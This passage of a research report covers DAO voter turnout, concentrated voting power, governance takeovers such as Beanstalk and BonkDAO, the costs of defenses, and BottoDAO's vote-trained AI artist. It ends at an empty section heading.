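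Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table takes Compound's average of 72 voters per proposal and its share of tokens cast from Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, and its numbers of holders and delegates in January 2023 from Feichtinger and colleagues. The last figure comes from *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024). The figures cover slightly different periods.

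| Measure of turnout at Compound | Result |
|---|---|
| Voters as a share of token holders | 0.03% |
| Voters as a share of delegates | 1.5% |
| Votes cast as a share of all tokens | 7.7% |
| Votes cast as a share of delegated tokens | 33% |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The last shows how active Compound's delegates are, weighted by their voting power, while the first shows how few token holders take part directly.

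Earlier studies also found low turnout. Fritsch and colleagues reported in 2022 that holders voted with fewer than 10% of all tokens in an average vote at Compound and Uniswap, compared with about 70% of shares at US companies' shareholder meetings. *New Online Communities* (DuPont, 2024) cites a turnout of 1.77% across 50 DAOs. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites one study with an average turnout of 6.3% and another in which the share of eligible voters who voted had fallen to between 1% and 2%. Turnout has stayed low across these studies, but they used different measures and different DAOs, so comparing them doesn't show how fast it has changed.

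### How few people can decide

Feichtinger and colleagues examined 21 voting systems at the end of January 2023. In 17 of them, fewer than ten delegates together held a majority of the voting power, and in about half, three or fewer did.

Power is even more concentrated among the votes cast than among the votes delegated. At Uniswap, 11 delegates together held a majority of the delegated votes. But Falk and colleagues found that the three or four largest voters could decide almost every proposal at Uniswap, Compound, the lending service Aave and the investment service Lido. Most delegates don't vote, so fewer large ones are needed to outvote the rest. The average vote at Lido drew only 6.5 voters.

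A quorum does little to prevent this. Madhwal and colleagues found 38 DAOs where the delegates they had recorded could together meet the quorum. In 24 of these, the largest delegate could meet it alone. That delegate might still lose the vote, but no one else would need to take part to meet the quorum. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than the total delegated voting power, so no proposal could pass until more people delegated their tokens.

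Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023), in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, identified the owners, administrators and developers of 872 DAOs, whom they call contributors. In 66 of these DAOs, or about 7.5%, contributors cast more than half of the votes on average, including contributors who voted in one DAO but worked on another. In about 20% of DAOs, the DAO's own contributors had decided at least one proposal by themselves.

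Contributors' median share of the votes was 4.3%, so these insiders don't dominate most DAOs. The true share may be higher because some contributors probably went unidentified.

Delegates with enough votes to decide a proposal do not necessarily use them against everyone else. Fritsch and colleagues compared the largest delegates, who together held at least 90% of the voting power, with all the others. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and one at Uniswap. On the Uniswap proposal, 50.5% of the large delegates' votes were in favor, compared with 34.5% of the small delegates' votes. The small delegates therefore usually got the result they voted for, although their votes were not needed to produce it.

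### Why most holders stay away

A small holder gains little by voting. Suppose someone owns one ten-thousandth of a DAO's tokens, and a proposal would raise the DAO's value by $1 million. The holder gains $100 if it passes, whether they vote or not. If their vote has one chance in a thousand of changing the result, it is worth ten cents to them on average, but reading the proposal may take an hour.

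Someone with a tenth of the tokens would gain $100,000 and is far more likely to affect the result, but needs no more time to read the proposal than a small holder does. Studies by Fritsch and colleagues and by Feichtinger and colleagues found that delegates with more voting power tend to vote more often. One exception was Uniswap's second-largest delegate, who had nearly 12.8 million votes but had never used them when Fritsch and colleagues collected their data.

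Concentrated voting power and low turnout reinforce each other. When a few large token holders can decide the result, small holders have less reason to vote, and when small holders stay away, the large ones need fewer votes to win.

Each vote on a blockchain is also a transaction that carries a fee. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) reports a finding by Dotan and colleagues that turnout is lower when fees are higher. But fees can't be the main cause of low turnout. According to DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025*, the average transaction cost on Ethereum, the blockchain most of these DAOs use, has fallen by 86% since 2021, and turnout is still low. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) notes that digital voting has not been shown to raise turnout in public elections, so a more convenient voting tool may not help much.

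For a time, voters also had a legal reason to worry, because a US financial regulator argued that everyone who had voted in a DAO called Ooki was liable for its violations of the law. Falk and colleagues say this frightened some DAO members but does not seem to have stopped people from voting in other DAOs.

### What happens when votes multiply

Voter fatigue is the tendency to vote less as the number of votes grows. It matters more for continuous steering than any other cause of low turnout, because this kind of steering requires a vote at every step.

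*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from DAOs. It covers 136 DAOs between spring 2020 and autumn 2022. For each quarter, Tchuente counted a DAO's proposals and its active voters, meaning addresses that voted at least once. Tchuente then compared each DAO with itself over time and looked for a point at which the number of active voters stopped keeping pace with the number of proposals.

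That point came at about 9.4 proposals a quarter, or roughly three a month. A 10% increase in proposals went with about 11% more active voters below that point, but only about 6% more above it. By this estimate, a DAO that goes from 4 proposals a quarter to 8 has roughly twice as many active voters, while one that goes from 20 to 40 has only about 50% more.

This does not directly show that turnout falls. People who vote once in a busy quarter count as active even if they ignore the other 39 proposals, so average turnout per vote could fall while the number of active voters rises. Tchuente doesn't claim that more proposals caused the change, because busy quarters may differ in other ways. A dispute, for example, could both produce proposals and draw people in.

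Tchuente also found that votes became more concentrated, steeply at first and then more slowly, as the number of proposals per active voter rose. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because a quarter with few active voters has more proposals per voter and its votes are also likely to come from fewer people.

DL News reports that the number of proposals fell by between 60% and 90% in 2025 at six large DAOs, including Aave, Lido and Uniswap. Median participation also fell at every DAO except Lido, which had changed its rules, although turnout might have recovered if fatigue had been keeping voters away. This doesn't rule out fatigue, since members who have lost the habit of voting may not return when the workload drops, and waning interest could have reduced both proposals and participation. But it suggests that holding fewer votes won't be enough to bring people back.

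A DAO can hold frequent votes without having low turnout. OpenChat, a messaging service run by a DAO, had more proposals than most of the DAOs on its platform. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports that OpenChat's participation was 52.4% in January 2024 and 71.4% that September. It also suggests that members who want to be active may lose interest if there are too few proposals.

Research on public elections gives stronger evidence of voter fatigue. *Election frequency and voter turnout* (2023) covers all significant elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019, along with two natural experiments. Frequent elections lowered turnout, even in the most important elections. *Understanding Voter Fatigue* (Kostelka, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 12,221 people in five countries. People considered it more acceptable not to vote when elections were frequent, even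 if they believed that voting is a duty, and the effect grew with the number of past elections. The experiment measured attitudes rather than turnout, but it offers one explanation for the lower turnout.

### Does low turnout matter?

One defense of low turnout is that delegates vote on behalf of people who don't have the time. ENS required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and Feichtinger and colleagues found that about 60% of its token holders had a say in an average vote, directly or through a delegate. Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* reports that the number of individual voters fell at Arbitrum, which runs a network built on Ethereum, but overall participation held steady because delegates cast a growing share of the votes.

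Delegation can offset low turnout only if delegates represent many people. At Compound and Uniswap, delegates who got most of their votes from a single holder controlled about 90% or more of the voting power. Some of these delegates may be the holders themselves, using a second address. At ENS, Gitcoin and Hop, about half the votes belonged to delegates with broader support. Delegation can therefore make low turnout fairly harmless at ENS, but it does much less for small holders at Compound.

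Another defense of low turnout is that many votes are uncontroversial. Uniswap's fee proposal, for example, won by more than 125 million votes to 742, so it didn't need more supporters to turn out. The small number of disagreements between large and small delegates also supports this view. However, proposals reach a binding vote only after an earlier poll has tested their support, so unpopular ideas may fail before they can show up as contested votes. Members also have to follow what is going on to know which votes they can safely skip.

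Turnout figures are also low partly because they count tokens that are locked or held by exchanges. In early 2023, one contract held about 61% of ENS tokens for release over the following years, and nobody could vote with them until then. Exchanges hold many other tokens for their customers. They could technically vote with these tokens but never have, according to a review by Balietti and colleagues.

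But idle tokens can't account for most of the gap between DAOs and other organizations. If half of all tokens were unavailable, the median turnout of 4.3% that Madhwal and colleagues found would rise only to 8.6%. More than 90% of the median DAO's tokens would have to be unavailable for its turnout to match the 45% average in Swiss referendums.

Idle tokens make quorums based on the total supply harder to reach. In 2025, Arbitrum considered lowering its quorum for major decisions from 5% of voting tokens to 4.5% because too few people were voting. Another proposal, published by Goverland, would make the quorum depend on how many votes holders had delegated, with a minimum of 150 million tokens and a maximum of 450 million for the most important changes. A quorum that falls with participation lets the DAO keep making decisions, but it also lets a smaller group make them.

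*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* cites Switzerland, where fewer than half of voters take part in a typical referendum but between 80% and 90% vote at least once in four years. DAO members may likewise vote only when a subject interests them, but nobody has yet tested this. If they do, low turnout in each vote would not mean that most members have given up. It would still cause problems for a plan that takes many votes to carry out, because different people would decide each part.

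### How a DAO differs from an agent steered step by step

DAO votes are slow. At the time of Falk and colleagues' study, voting lasted three days at Compound, seven at Uniswap and Lido, and three or ten at Aave, and discussion came first. That is too long to wait in an emergency, so many DAOs let a small council pause the software or cancel a decision. A crowd steering an AI agent would probably need someone with similar powers.

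Many DAO votes also decide more than a single step. Uniswap's members voted once on a fee rule that the software applies to every trade, so the vote was closer to choosing part of a policy than to telling a robot to turn left.

This makes it hard to apply Tchuente's threshold to faster systems. The forty people steering a hospital robot with a vote every ten seconds would exceed 9.4 votes in about a minute and a half. Each vote takes far less effort than reading a financial proposal, so they could certainly handle more of them. But nobody could watch a corridor for months, and a robot that works all day would soon depend on whoever was still paying attention.

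The other major difference is that voting power in a DAO depends on wealth. A large holder who cares little about a decision can outvote thousands of small holders who care a great deal. If each person had one vote, three or four people could decide nearly every vote only if hardly anyone else took part. But the organizers would then have to make sure each voter was a different person, which Microsoft failed to do in the Kasparov game.

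## How organized minorities have captured DAO votes

When few members vote, a small bloc can steer a DAO. Suppose a bloc holds a share b of all votes and always uses them, while everyone else turns out at rate t and votes against it. The opposition then casts t(1 − b) of all votes, so the bloc wins when

b > t / (1 + t)

Madhwal and colleagues found a median turnout of 4.3%. At that turnout, a bloc with about 4.1% of all votes can win even if everyone else who votes opposes it. If 40% of the other voters side with the bloc and 60% oppose it, most of their votes cancel out, and the bloc can win with less than 1%.

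| Turnout among everyone else | Share the bloc needs if they all oppose it | Share it needs if they split 60–40 against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.20% |
| 4.3% | 4.1% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 50% | 16.7% |

A quorum can raise these figures, because the bloc may have to reach it almost alone. Publicity can also raise them, because a visible threat may bring out members who don't usually vote, so a bloc gains by acting before its opponents notice.

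### Borrowing a majority for a moment

On April 17, 2022, an attacker used borrowed votes to empty Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Members received votes for depositing crypto assets. According to *Explained*, a series on crypto thefts by the security company Halborn, Beanstalk had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after 24 hours.

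An attacker submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets, waited a day, and took out a flash loan. This kind of loan needs no collateral because the blockchain transaction fails unless the borrower repays the loan within it. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports that the attacker deposited about $350 million of borrowed money, which supplied the votes to pass the proposal. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker made $76 million. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that Beanstalk offered the attacker a bounty for returning 90% of the money.

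Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, blamed a flaw that left the voting system open to flash loans, and said the code in use differed from the code it had checked. The developers disputed this account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

Higher turnout would not have saved Beanstalk, because the attacker could borrow a majority of all the votes. A DAO can block this method by counting only the tokens that people held before voting opened. A borrower has to repay a flash loan within a single transaction, so the loan would then bring no votes. An attacker would have to hold tokens for longer, which costs more and risks a fall in their price.

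### Buying enough tokens to meet the quorum

The attacker who took about $21 million from BonkDAO in July 2026 paid for most or all of the votes. BonkDAO manages a fund for BONK, a token that began as a joke about dogs. QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026) describes a proposal, submitted on June 30, that promised to reform the DAO but also contained an instruction to send 4.43 trillion BONK to a wallet the proposer controlled.

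On July 4 and 5, a second wallet bought and borrowed about 882 billion BONK for around $4.4 million. The quorum was 1% of the supply, or 880 billion. When voting closed on July 6, the proposal had about 882.4 billion votes in favor and 0.7 billion against. The software made the transfer in the same transaction that closed the vote.

Outvoting the opposition would have cost only about $3,500 at the price the attacker paid, so almost all the money went toward meeting the quorum. The quorum made the attack more than a thousand times as expensive, but the attack was still profitable because the DAO's fund held five times as many tokens as the quorum required.

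A quorum of 5% would have removed that profit, at least for an attacker who bought all the tokens and couldn't resell them. But a DAO with typical turnout would then miss that quorum in many ordinary votes.

BonkDAO notified the police, and the South Korean exchange Upbit suspended BONK deposits and withdrawals, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that the attacker moved most of the tokens to a new joint account called "BONK 2.0".

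### Proposals with hidden effects

Public code protects a DAO only if somebody reads it in time to act. Anyone could have read BonkDAO's transfer instruction during the six days of voting, but Halborn's *Explained* entry on the attack counts only six voting wallets outside the attacker's control. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says that members had voted down a nearly identical proposal, aimed at a token from the Reserve project, within 24 hours of its discovery. Hypernative sells monitoring and was advertising a customer's success, but the contrast with BonkDAO is plausible.

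Voters can miss an attack if they read only a proposal's description. In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where crypto payments come from, approved a proposal that its author said worked like an earlier one. The author had added a function that made it possible to replace the code after the vote, and used the new code to gain more votes than all the other members combined.

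An attack on Term Labs, a lending business, relied on a disguised proposal and extremely low turnout. Depositors in its investment vaults could vote only after converting their shares into a separate form that carried votes, and hardly anyone had done so. Anmol (2026), in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, reports that the attacker bought a majority for about half an ether, roughly $1,200 in cryptocurrency. According to Rekt's *Term Labs*, a single deposit gave the attacker all the votes in five vaults and about 91% in another.

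On August 23, 2026, an attacker took about $8.5 million from six Term Finance vaults using a proposal that looked routine, but whose first actions switched off the delay on the vaults' transactions. Proposals faced a seven-day delay and depositors could veto them, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), but neither safeguard stopped the attack, and the depositors who could have vetoed the proposal had not been voting.

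### Renting votes without the tokens

Buying votes can be much cheaper than buying tokens. Token holders can delegate their votes to LobbyFi, a service that sells the use of them. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 a buyer paid about $10,000 for 19.3 million votes in Arbitrum's DAO. The tokens behind those votes were worth more than $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15% of their value. The votes went to a candidate for a committee that oversees the DAO's work, and they outweighed the votes of some of the DAO's best-known delegates.

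Votes can be this cheap because each seller expects their own vote to make almost no difference. Suppose 1,000 people own equal shares of a $20 million fund, and a buyer wants to pass a proposal to steal it. Each owner would lose $20,000 if it passed, but someone who thinks their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the result expects to lose only $20 by selling it. The buyer could get 501 votes for about $10,000 and take the whole fund, including the sellers' shares.

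DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes how vote-buying markets let passive holders earn money from votes they would not have used and let active members with few tokens gain influence. These markets can therefore raise turnout while making the result less representative of what members want.

Later in 2025, the security company blockful bought LobbyFi votes to support its own candidacy for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes and veto the DAO's decisions. The company wanted to demonstrate the danger of vote buying and planned to resign if it won, as it explains in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*. One delegate put the cost at 1.4 ether. Other delegates then used votes they had held back to push blockful out of the winning places.

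In their replies, members disagreed widely about what counts as an attack. Some praised blockful for revealing a weakness cheaply. Entropy, another participant, accused blockful of creating the emergency it wanted to be paid to study, and of risking Arbitrum's reputation. blockful answered that it had first warned the Arbitrum Foundation and unsuccessfully asked for a grant. It also argued that candidates who vote for themselves with their own tokens do the same thing at a higher price.

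That argument leaves out what happens after the vote. Someone who owns 19 million tokens loses money if a bad decision lowers their price, whereas someone who has rented the votes does not. But the difference shrinks if the owner can sell quickly.

blockful estimated that about 30 million votes would guarantee a council seat. Buying the tokens would have cost $8.5 million, while renting the same number of votes at the April price would have cost about $16,000. LobbyFi didn't have that many Arbitrum votes to rent, however, and a larger purchase might have raised the price.

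Exchanges hold many more tokens for their customers. According to blockful, the exchange Binance held over 800 million Arbitrum tokens, enough to remove council members. Exchanges have generally not voted with customers' tokens, but in March 2020 Binance and two other exchanges did so on the blockchain Steem. They helped the entrepreneur Justin Sun, who had bought the main company behind Steem, replace the people running the network.

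### A minority that turned up and won

The Golden Boys, a group of investors led by someone using the name Humpy, won a vote at Compound on Proposal 289, which would put 499,000 of the DAO's COMP tokens for one year into an investment vault the group had designed. The proposal's text on Tally, a voting site, presented the vault as a way for COMP holders to earn income. It passed on July 28, 2024, by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. The group won without borrowing votes for a few seconds or hiding a payment. Critics said a small group had forced the proposal through after buying large numbers of tokens.

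Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. But their votes represented about 13% of the 10 million COMP in existence, well above Compound's usual turnout. The opposition mobilized but lost by less than 0.5% of all COMP.

Bankless reports that Compound had already rejected two versions of the plan that asked for 92,000 COMP. A bloc that can keep proposing the same thing has an advantage because its opponents have to defeat every attempt. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, a bloc that tried ten times would have an 89% chance of winning at least once.

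The $24 million payment could also have let the Golden Boys decide later votes. If they controlled all the votes in favor and could vote with the new tokens too, they would have had about 1.18 million votes, almost twice as many as their opponents. Bankless warned that the group could then approve nearly anything.

The payment never went ahead. The Golden Boys agreed to cancel it in exchange for a product that would let holders earn a return on their COMP, according to Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product*. Meanwhile, delegates had proposed a longer delay before decisions took effect.

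Whether this was an attack depends partly on what members think a vote should be allowed to decide. The Golden Boys submitted their plan openly, and anyone with COMP could oppose it. A few large delegates usually decide Compound's votes, and nobody calls it an attack when they agree. A minority that cares more about a question than everyone else has good reason to organize, especially if it would otherwise lose every vote.

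However, the Golden Boys were asking for control of money that belonged to all the members, including those who voted no. Higher turnout would not solve this problem, since 51% of members could also vote to pay themselves from the common fund. The DAO could forbid people from voting on payments to themselves, but they could get around the rule by voting from other addresses. The case against the Beanstalk attacker is much clearer, because that attacker gave opponents no chance to respond, held the votes only for a moment, and had no reason to care what happened to Beanstalk afterwards.

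### Coalitions and the timing of votes

A bloc can also influence a DAO over many votes without stealing anything. *Voter coalitions and democracy in Decentralized Finance* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) looked for such blocs at MakerDAO, which runs a lending system and issues a digital dollar called DAI. The study used software to group 1,717 voters by how similarly they voted in 809 polls between August 2019 and July 2022.

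The software found three groups. The largest had the most voters and cast the most votes, but the smaller ones could still win polls. When the largest group cast a greater share of the votes, DAI's price tended to be less stable and the lending system's daily revenue lower. The opposite tended to happen when the smaller groups cast a greater share.

These groups may not be blocs, since people with similar interests can vote alike without agreeing to do so. Sun and colleagues also treated missing a poll as abstaining, so two people who rarely vote look similar whatever their opinions. The results also don't show that the largest group caused the instability, since a drop in DAI's price might have brought more of that group's members out to vote.

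Timing matters when voters can see the running tally. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* cites a study of more than 1.3 million polls on the scheduling site Doodle, in which early voters influenced the result more than late ones. The paper's model has two opposing camps of equal size and a third group, just as large, that follows whoever is ahead. If the followers never vote in the first round, both camps do best to vote immediately, because a camp that waits while its rival votes will lose the followers and therefore the election.

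If some followers may vote early, a camp can also gain by waiting, because it might find that it is already winning and doesn't need to vote. In some versions of the model, both camps wait until the last minute.

The two camps in the model know about each other, but a bloc that nobody expects has a further reason to vote late, because its opponents then have no time to respond. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports a blockchain researcher's claim that a last-minute vote put an attacker in control of Hifi Finance's DAO that October. About $1 million in collateral was then moved.

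Some DAOs extend the voting period when votes arrive late. This gives opponents time to react but slows down urgent decisions, and votes at Compound already took an average of 1.64 days to reach a quorum. Hiding the tally until voting closes would stop people from siding with whichever option is ahead, but it would also hide an attack in progress.

### What the defenses cost

A delay between a vote and its execution gives members a second chance to notice an attack. QuillAudits recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours for payments from a DAO's funds. In August 2026, Binance's security team spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at another DAO's $1.2 million fund with less than 48 hours left (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). The team could have done little about BonkDAO, where the payment immediately followed the vote.

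But a delay slows repairs as well as attacks. In September 2021, Compound's members approved a faulty upgrade that paid tokens to the wrong people. Madhwal and colleagues note that the correction had to go through the same slow voting process as the upgrade.

A council with a veto can act faster. In November 2023, Aave paused some of its markets after a security flaw was discovered, and its members later voted on how to reopen them. But a council also creates a second center of power, which a bloc may try to capture instead. At Arbitrum, for example, anyone who controlled four of the Security Council's twelve seats could block an emergency upgrade. Madhwal and colleagues suggest judging such a council by what it can do, how long its measures last, and whether members can review those measures and replace the council.

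When a DAO votes on an outside platform, the people who carry out the results can refuse to do so, which gives them an informal veto. Balietti and colleagues list this as a risk because those people can also ignore a legitimate vote.

When members lose interest, a high quorum can prevent a DAO from even shutting down, but the tokens needed to meet a low quorum are cheap to buy. In October 2026, Abracadabra, a lending project, needed two votes to shut itself down. It succeeded only after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000 (Harrison, 2026, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*).

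Requiring voters to lock up their tokens for months or years would stop people from voting with flash loans and make voters live with their decisions. It would also discourage small holders who might need the money, so turnout could fall further. Locking doesn't prevent vote selling, because holders can sell the use of a vote while the token stays locked. Curve, a trading service, gives votes only to holders who lock their tokens, yet DefiLlama describes a market that pays holders for those votes.

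A DAO that checked identities could give each person one vote, so an attacker could no longer buy a majority on an exchange. Members would have to give up some privacy, and someone would have to run the checks. An attacker could still pay members to vote a certain way. A secret ballot makes this harder because the buyer can't check how they voted, but it doesn't help if members hand over their votes to a service.

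The right to leave with one's share protects people who have already lost a vote. A DAO called Moloch introduced this idea in 2019. Members who had not supported a proposal had several days after the vote to withdraw their part of the common fund before the proposal took effect. If holders of 95% of a $20 million fund left, a bloc with the other 5% would control only $1 million. But members have to notice the danger in time, and a DAO that lets people leave easily may struggle to fund long projects.

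Steem's users had no such right, but many left anyway. They copied the blockchain under the name Hive and excluded the tokens that Sun had acquired. Forty people who share one hospital robot couldn't leave in either way, because the robot can't be copied like software or divided like money.

### Why a fast agent can't wait

A delay works well for a DAO's funds because most payments can wait two days. But with even a 30-second delay, a robot that takes a vote every ten seconds would carry out each decision three votes late, perhaps after it had passed the junction. Players of Twitch Plays Pokémon found that a crowd whose commands arrive late can go around in circles even when most people want the same thing.

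The BonkDAO attacker had to win only one vote to get the whole prize, but a bloc steering a robot usually has to keep winning, and its opponents can turn the robot around if they regain control. The danger is a single action that nobody can undo, such as driving down a staircase.

The designers could rule out those steps in advance, so that no vote could make the robot exceed a certain speed or approach the stairs. They could also give a nurse a stop button, which would work immediately but let one person overrule the crowd. Delays would still suit slower decisions, such as buying equipment or changing the voting rule. The limits would need at least as much protection, since the Term Labs attacker began by using a vote to switch off the delay.

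## Botto: an AI artist trained by weekly votes

Members of BottoDAO steer and train an AI system called Botto by voting. Botto has generated images since October 2021, and members vote every week on which one to sell. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto with the software collective ElevenYellow, according to CNBC. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that income from the images keeps the system running.

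Each vote helps pick the week's winner and becomes training data that changes which images the software later makes and shows. Botto therefore combines step votes with a policy that the software keeps learning from them.

### The weekly loop

*Botto*, a 2022 paper by Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, describes the loop. A prompt generator combined random words and whole sentences into text prompts, and image models turned these into 4,000 images a week. Another program, the taste model, predicted how people would vote and kept 350 of them. Holders of the project's governance token, BOTTO, then saw these images two at a time and chose one from each pair. Their votes carried more weight if they staked (locked up) more tokens.

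The project turned the winner into an NFT, a blockchain record of who owns a digital item, and auctioned it on SuperRare. The votes then helped train the prompt generator and the taste model. The makers regarded writing a prompt or altering an image as cheating, and nobody could do either, although the makers had supplied a few hand-picked prompts at the start.

The loop still works this way in 2026, but on a larger scale. Project co-lead Simon Hudson told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that Botto produces about 70,000 images a week. Chung and Holland report in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* that voters still receive 350 new images a week. On these figures, the taste model discards 99.5% of images before anyone votes, up from about 91% in 2022.

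Members now vote with points, which they get mainly by staking tokens. Every account also receives 100 free points a week, according to Botto's *Access Passes*. A guide on Botto's website describes a pool of 1,050 images. Each week 350 new ones enter, while the winner and the 349 least popular leave. Members can vote for or against images, and the most popular go to a final 24-hour vote.

Over time, the software has taken over some decisions that members used to make:

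| Decision | Originally or in earlier years | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which images voters see | Taste model | Taste model |
| Which image wins the week | Members' votes | Members' votes, with a test of the software's own choice |
| The winner's description | Members' votes | Software |
| The theme for each 13 weeks | Members chose from the software's suggestions | Software |
| Image models, budgets and exhibitions | Token votes | Token votes |

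Members used to vote on descriptions because the early language models were unreliable. After the models improved, a proposal on Goverland ended those votes in 2025. Chung and Holland report that "Collapse Aesthetics" was the first theme the software picked by itself.

*BIP-96*, by MannyBotto, proposed a test in which Botto picks its own weekly winner from the 20 most popular images and publishes its reasons. Members' votes would still decide the real winner during the test. The DAO approved the proposal in May 2026 with 3.25 million tokens in favor and none against. If members later adopt the method permanently, their votes will only shortlist images and train the software.

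### Learning a crowd's taste

Klingemann and colleagues don't give the taste model's formula, but a standard way to learn from choices between pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each image a score s and predicts that image A will beat image B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If image A has a score of 2 and image B has a score of 1, A should win about 73% of the time. When people choose B more often than predicted, the program raises B's score and lowers A's. It also learns how features such as colors or faces affect the result, so it can score images nobody has seen. This lets a few hundred people indirectly sort tens of thousands of images.

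The model learns from votes, which may not reflect what most voters prefer. Suppose 150 people each give their 100 free points to a picture of flowers, and one large token holder gives 100,000 points to a portrait. The portrait then gets 87% of the points. If the program weights its training by points, it will learn that portraits are popular, although 150 of the 151 voters chose the flowers.

### When votes change the options

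At Botto, voting against an option may make it rarer, whereas voters who lose a step vote can usually choose the same option next time. The project's guide gives the example of a popular image with flowers, which leads to more flower-related words in the prompts and more flowers among the images the taste model keeps.

Even a mild preference can have a large effect within weeks in a loop like this. Suppose one image in ten has flowers, and each of these gets 1.5 times as many votes as an image without them. If each week's mix followed the previous week's votes exactly, about 86% of images would have flowers after ten weeks. People who dislike flowers would lose most of the votes and have few images without flowers to vote for.

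The taste model also has a kind of agenda power because it controls what reaches the ballot, so it can make mistakes that voters have no chance to correct. For example, if it wrongly learns that people dislike portraits and stops showing them, nobody can vote for one.

Klingemann and colleagues therefore included some images unlike those the taste model predicts will do well, to keep the system from getting stuck in a niche. They don't say how many. In the flower example, filling 15% of each week's selection from the original random mix would hold flower pictures at about 61% in the long run. The unfamiliar images would also let voters show that the taste model was wrong.

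There is little evidence on how well this works. Estorick, in an essay on Botto's first year, found that over time the 52 weekly winners became less varied in color and showed fewer human figures and more animals and other nonhuman forms. The winners therefore narrowed somewhat despite the unfamiliar images, but they might have narrowed more without them. The winners are also weak evidence about the other images on offer, since voters may have chosen similar favorites from a varied selection.

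A better test would be to run two versions of the taste model, one with unfamiliar images and one without, and compare what they offer after a few months. Later changes in Botto's style are hard to interpret because the project also changes themes every 13 weeks and adds new image models.

New image models get temporary protection from the vote. Under a proposal on Goverland, a new model starts with 15% of the voting pool, and the project removes it if its share is below 5% at the end of the period. If each of its images got 10% fewer votes than the others, and each week's votes set its share of the next week's pool, that share would fall to about 4% after 13 weeks. A model that was only slightly less popular could therefore be removed before voters got used to it.

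### Participation and money

By late 2022, Botto had sold 42 works for more than 770 ether, or about $2.47 million at the exchange rates at the time. Fortune (2023) reported about $3 million in sales from more than 75 works by April 2023, so the later works sold for much less on average.

A review of 2025 on Botto's website gives that year's revenue as 644.7 ether, about $1.84 million before marketplace fees. This included 100 ether from the sale of one early work, as well as income from a series made with p5.js, a tool for drawing with code, which the project exhibited in London in February 2025. For that series, the software used people's written comments as well as their votes, and active participants received a larger share of the money. In March 2026, Chung and Holland put total sales since 2021 at more than $6 million.

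Chung and Holland also report that the community had more than 28,000 members, about 5,000 of them active. But Hudson told Meier that only 100 to 200 people usually vote each week, which is 2% to 4% of the active members. Policy votes can draw even fewer people, such as the 34 who voted on the new year's schedule when verox.eth (2024) put it to the DAO.

With so few voters, most images get little attention. If 150 people each looked at 60 images, an image in a pool of 1,050 would get fewer than nine looks on average. BottoDAO's *BIP-98* proposed cutting the pool to 512, which would roughly double the looks per image. It argued that this would improve both discussion and the training data, but conceded that members would see less of what Botto can produce. The page posted by MannyBotto (2026) showed 71.9% support for the plan about five hours before the vote closed.

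### Voting for what will sell

Members can vote for the image they like best or for the one they expect to sell for the most. In Botto's first year, the project used sales income to buy and destroy BOTTO tokens, which was meant to make the remaining tokens more valuable. Klingemann and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to vote for images that would fetch high prices.

Members later changed the system, and voters now share 40% of auction revenue in proportion to the points they spend, according to MannyBotto's *BIP-100*. Another 10% rewards reputation earned through useful activity, under hudsonsims.eth's plan in *BIP-83 (F): Reputation-based rewards*.

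Large token holders have the most influence over the vote and a much stronger financial incentive to ignore their own taste. Suppose a member prefers an image that would sell for 1 ether over one that would sell for 3, with ether at about $2,080. A member who spends 0.1% of the week's points would earn about $1.70 more if the more expensive image won, and could hardly ever change the result. A member who spends 30% would earn about $500 more and might be able to decide the vote.

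The taste model receives the same kind of data whether voters are estimating a sale price or expressing their own taste. If voters assign most points by expected price, the model will learn to predict what buyers want instead of what voters like. Auctions only partly test the price estimates, because they don't show what the losing images would have sold for.

Hudson says that some voters come from financial trading and expect Botto to work like a trading business, but gives no figures on how many vote for profit. Hudson thinks putting the token's price first would eventually destroy the project. Members have also argued about whether to withhold works when prices are low, as human artists often do. In early 2026, MannyBotto's plan in *BIP-93* set a minimum price of 1 ether, so a winning image may now stay unsold.

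### Many labelers and a few large holders

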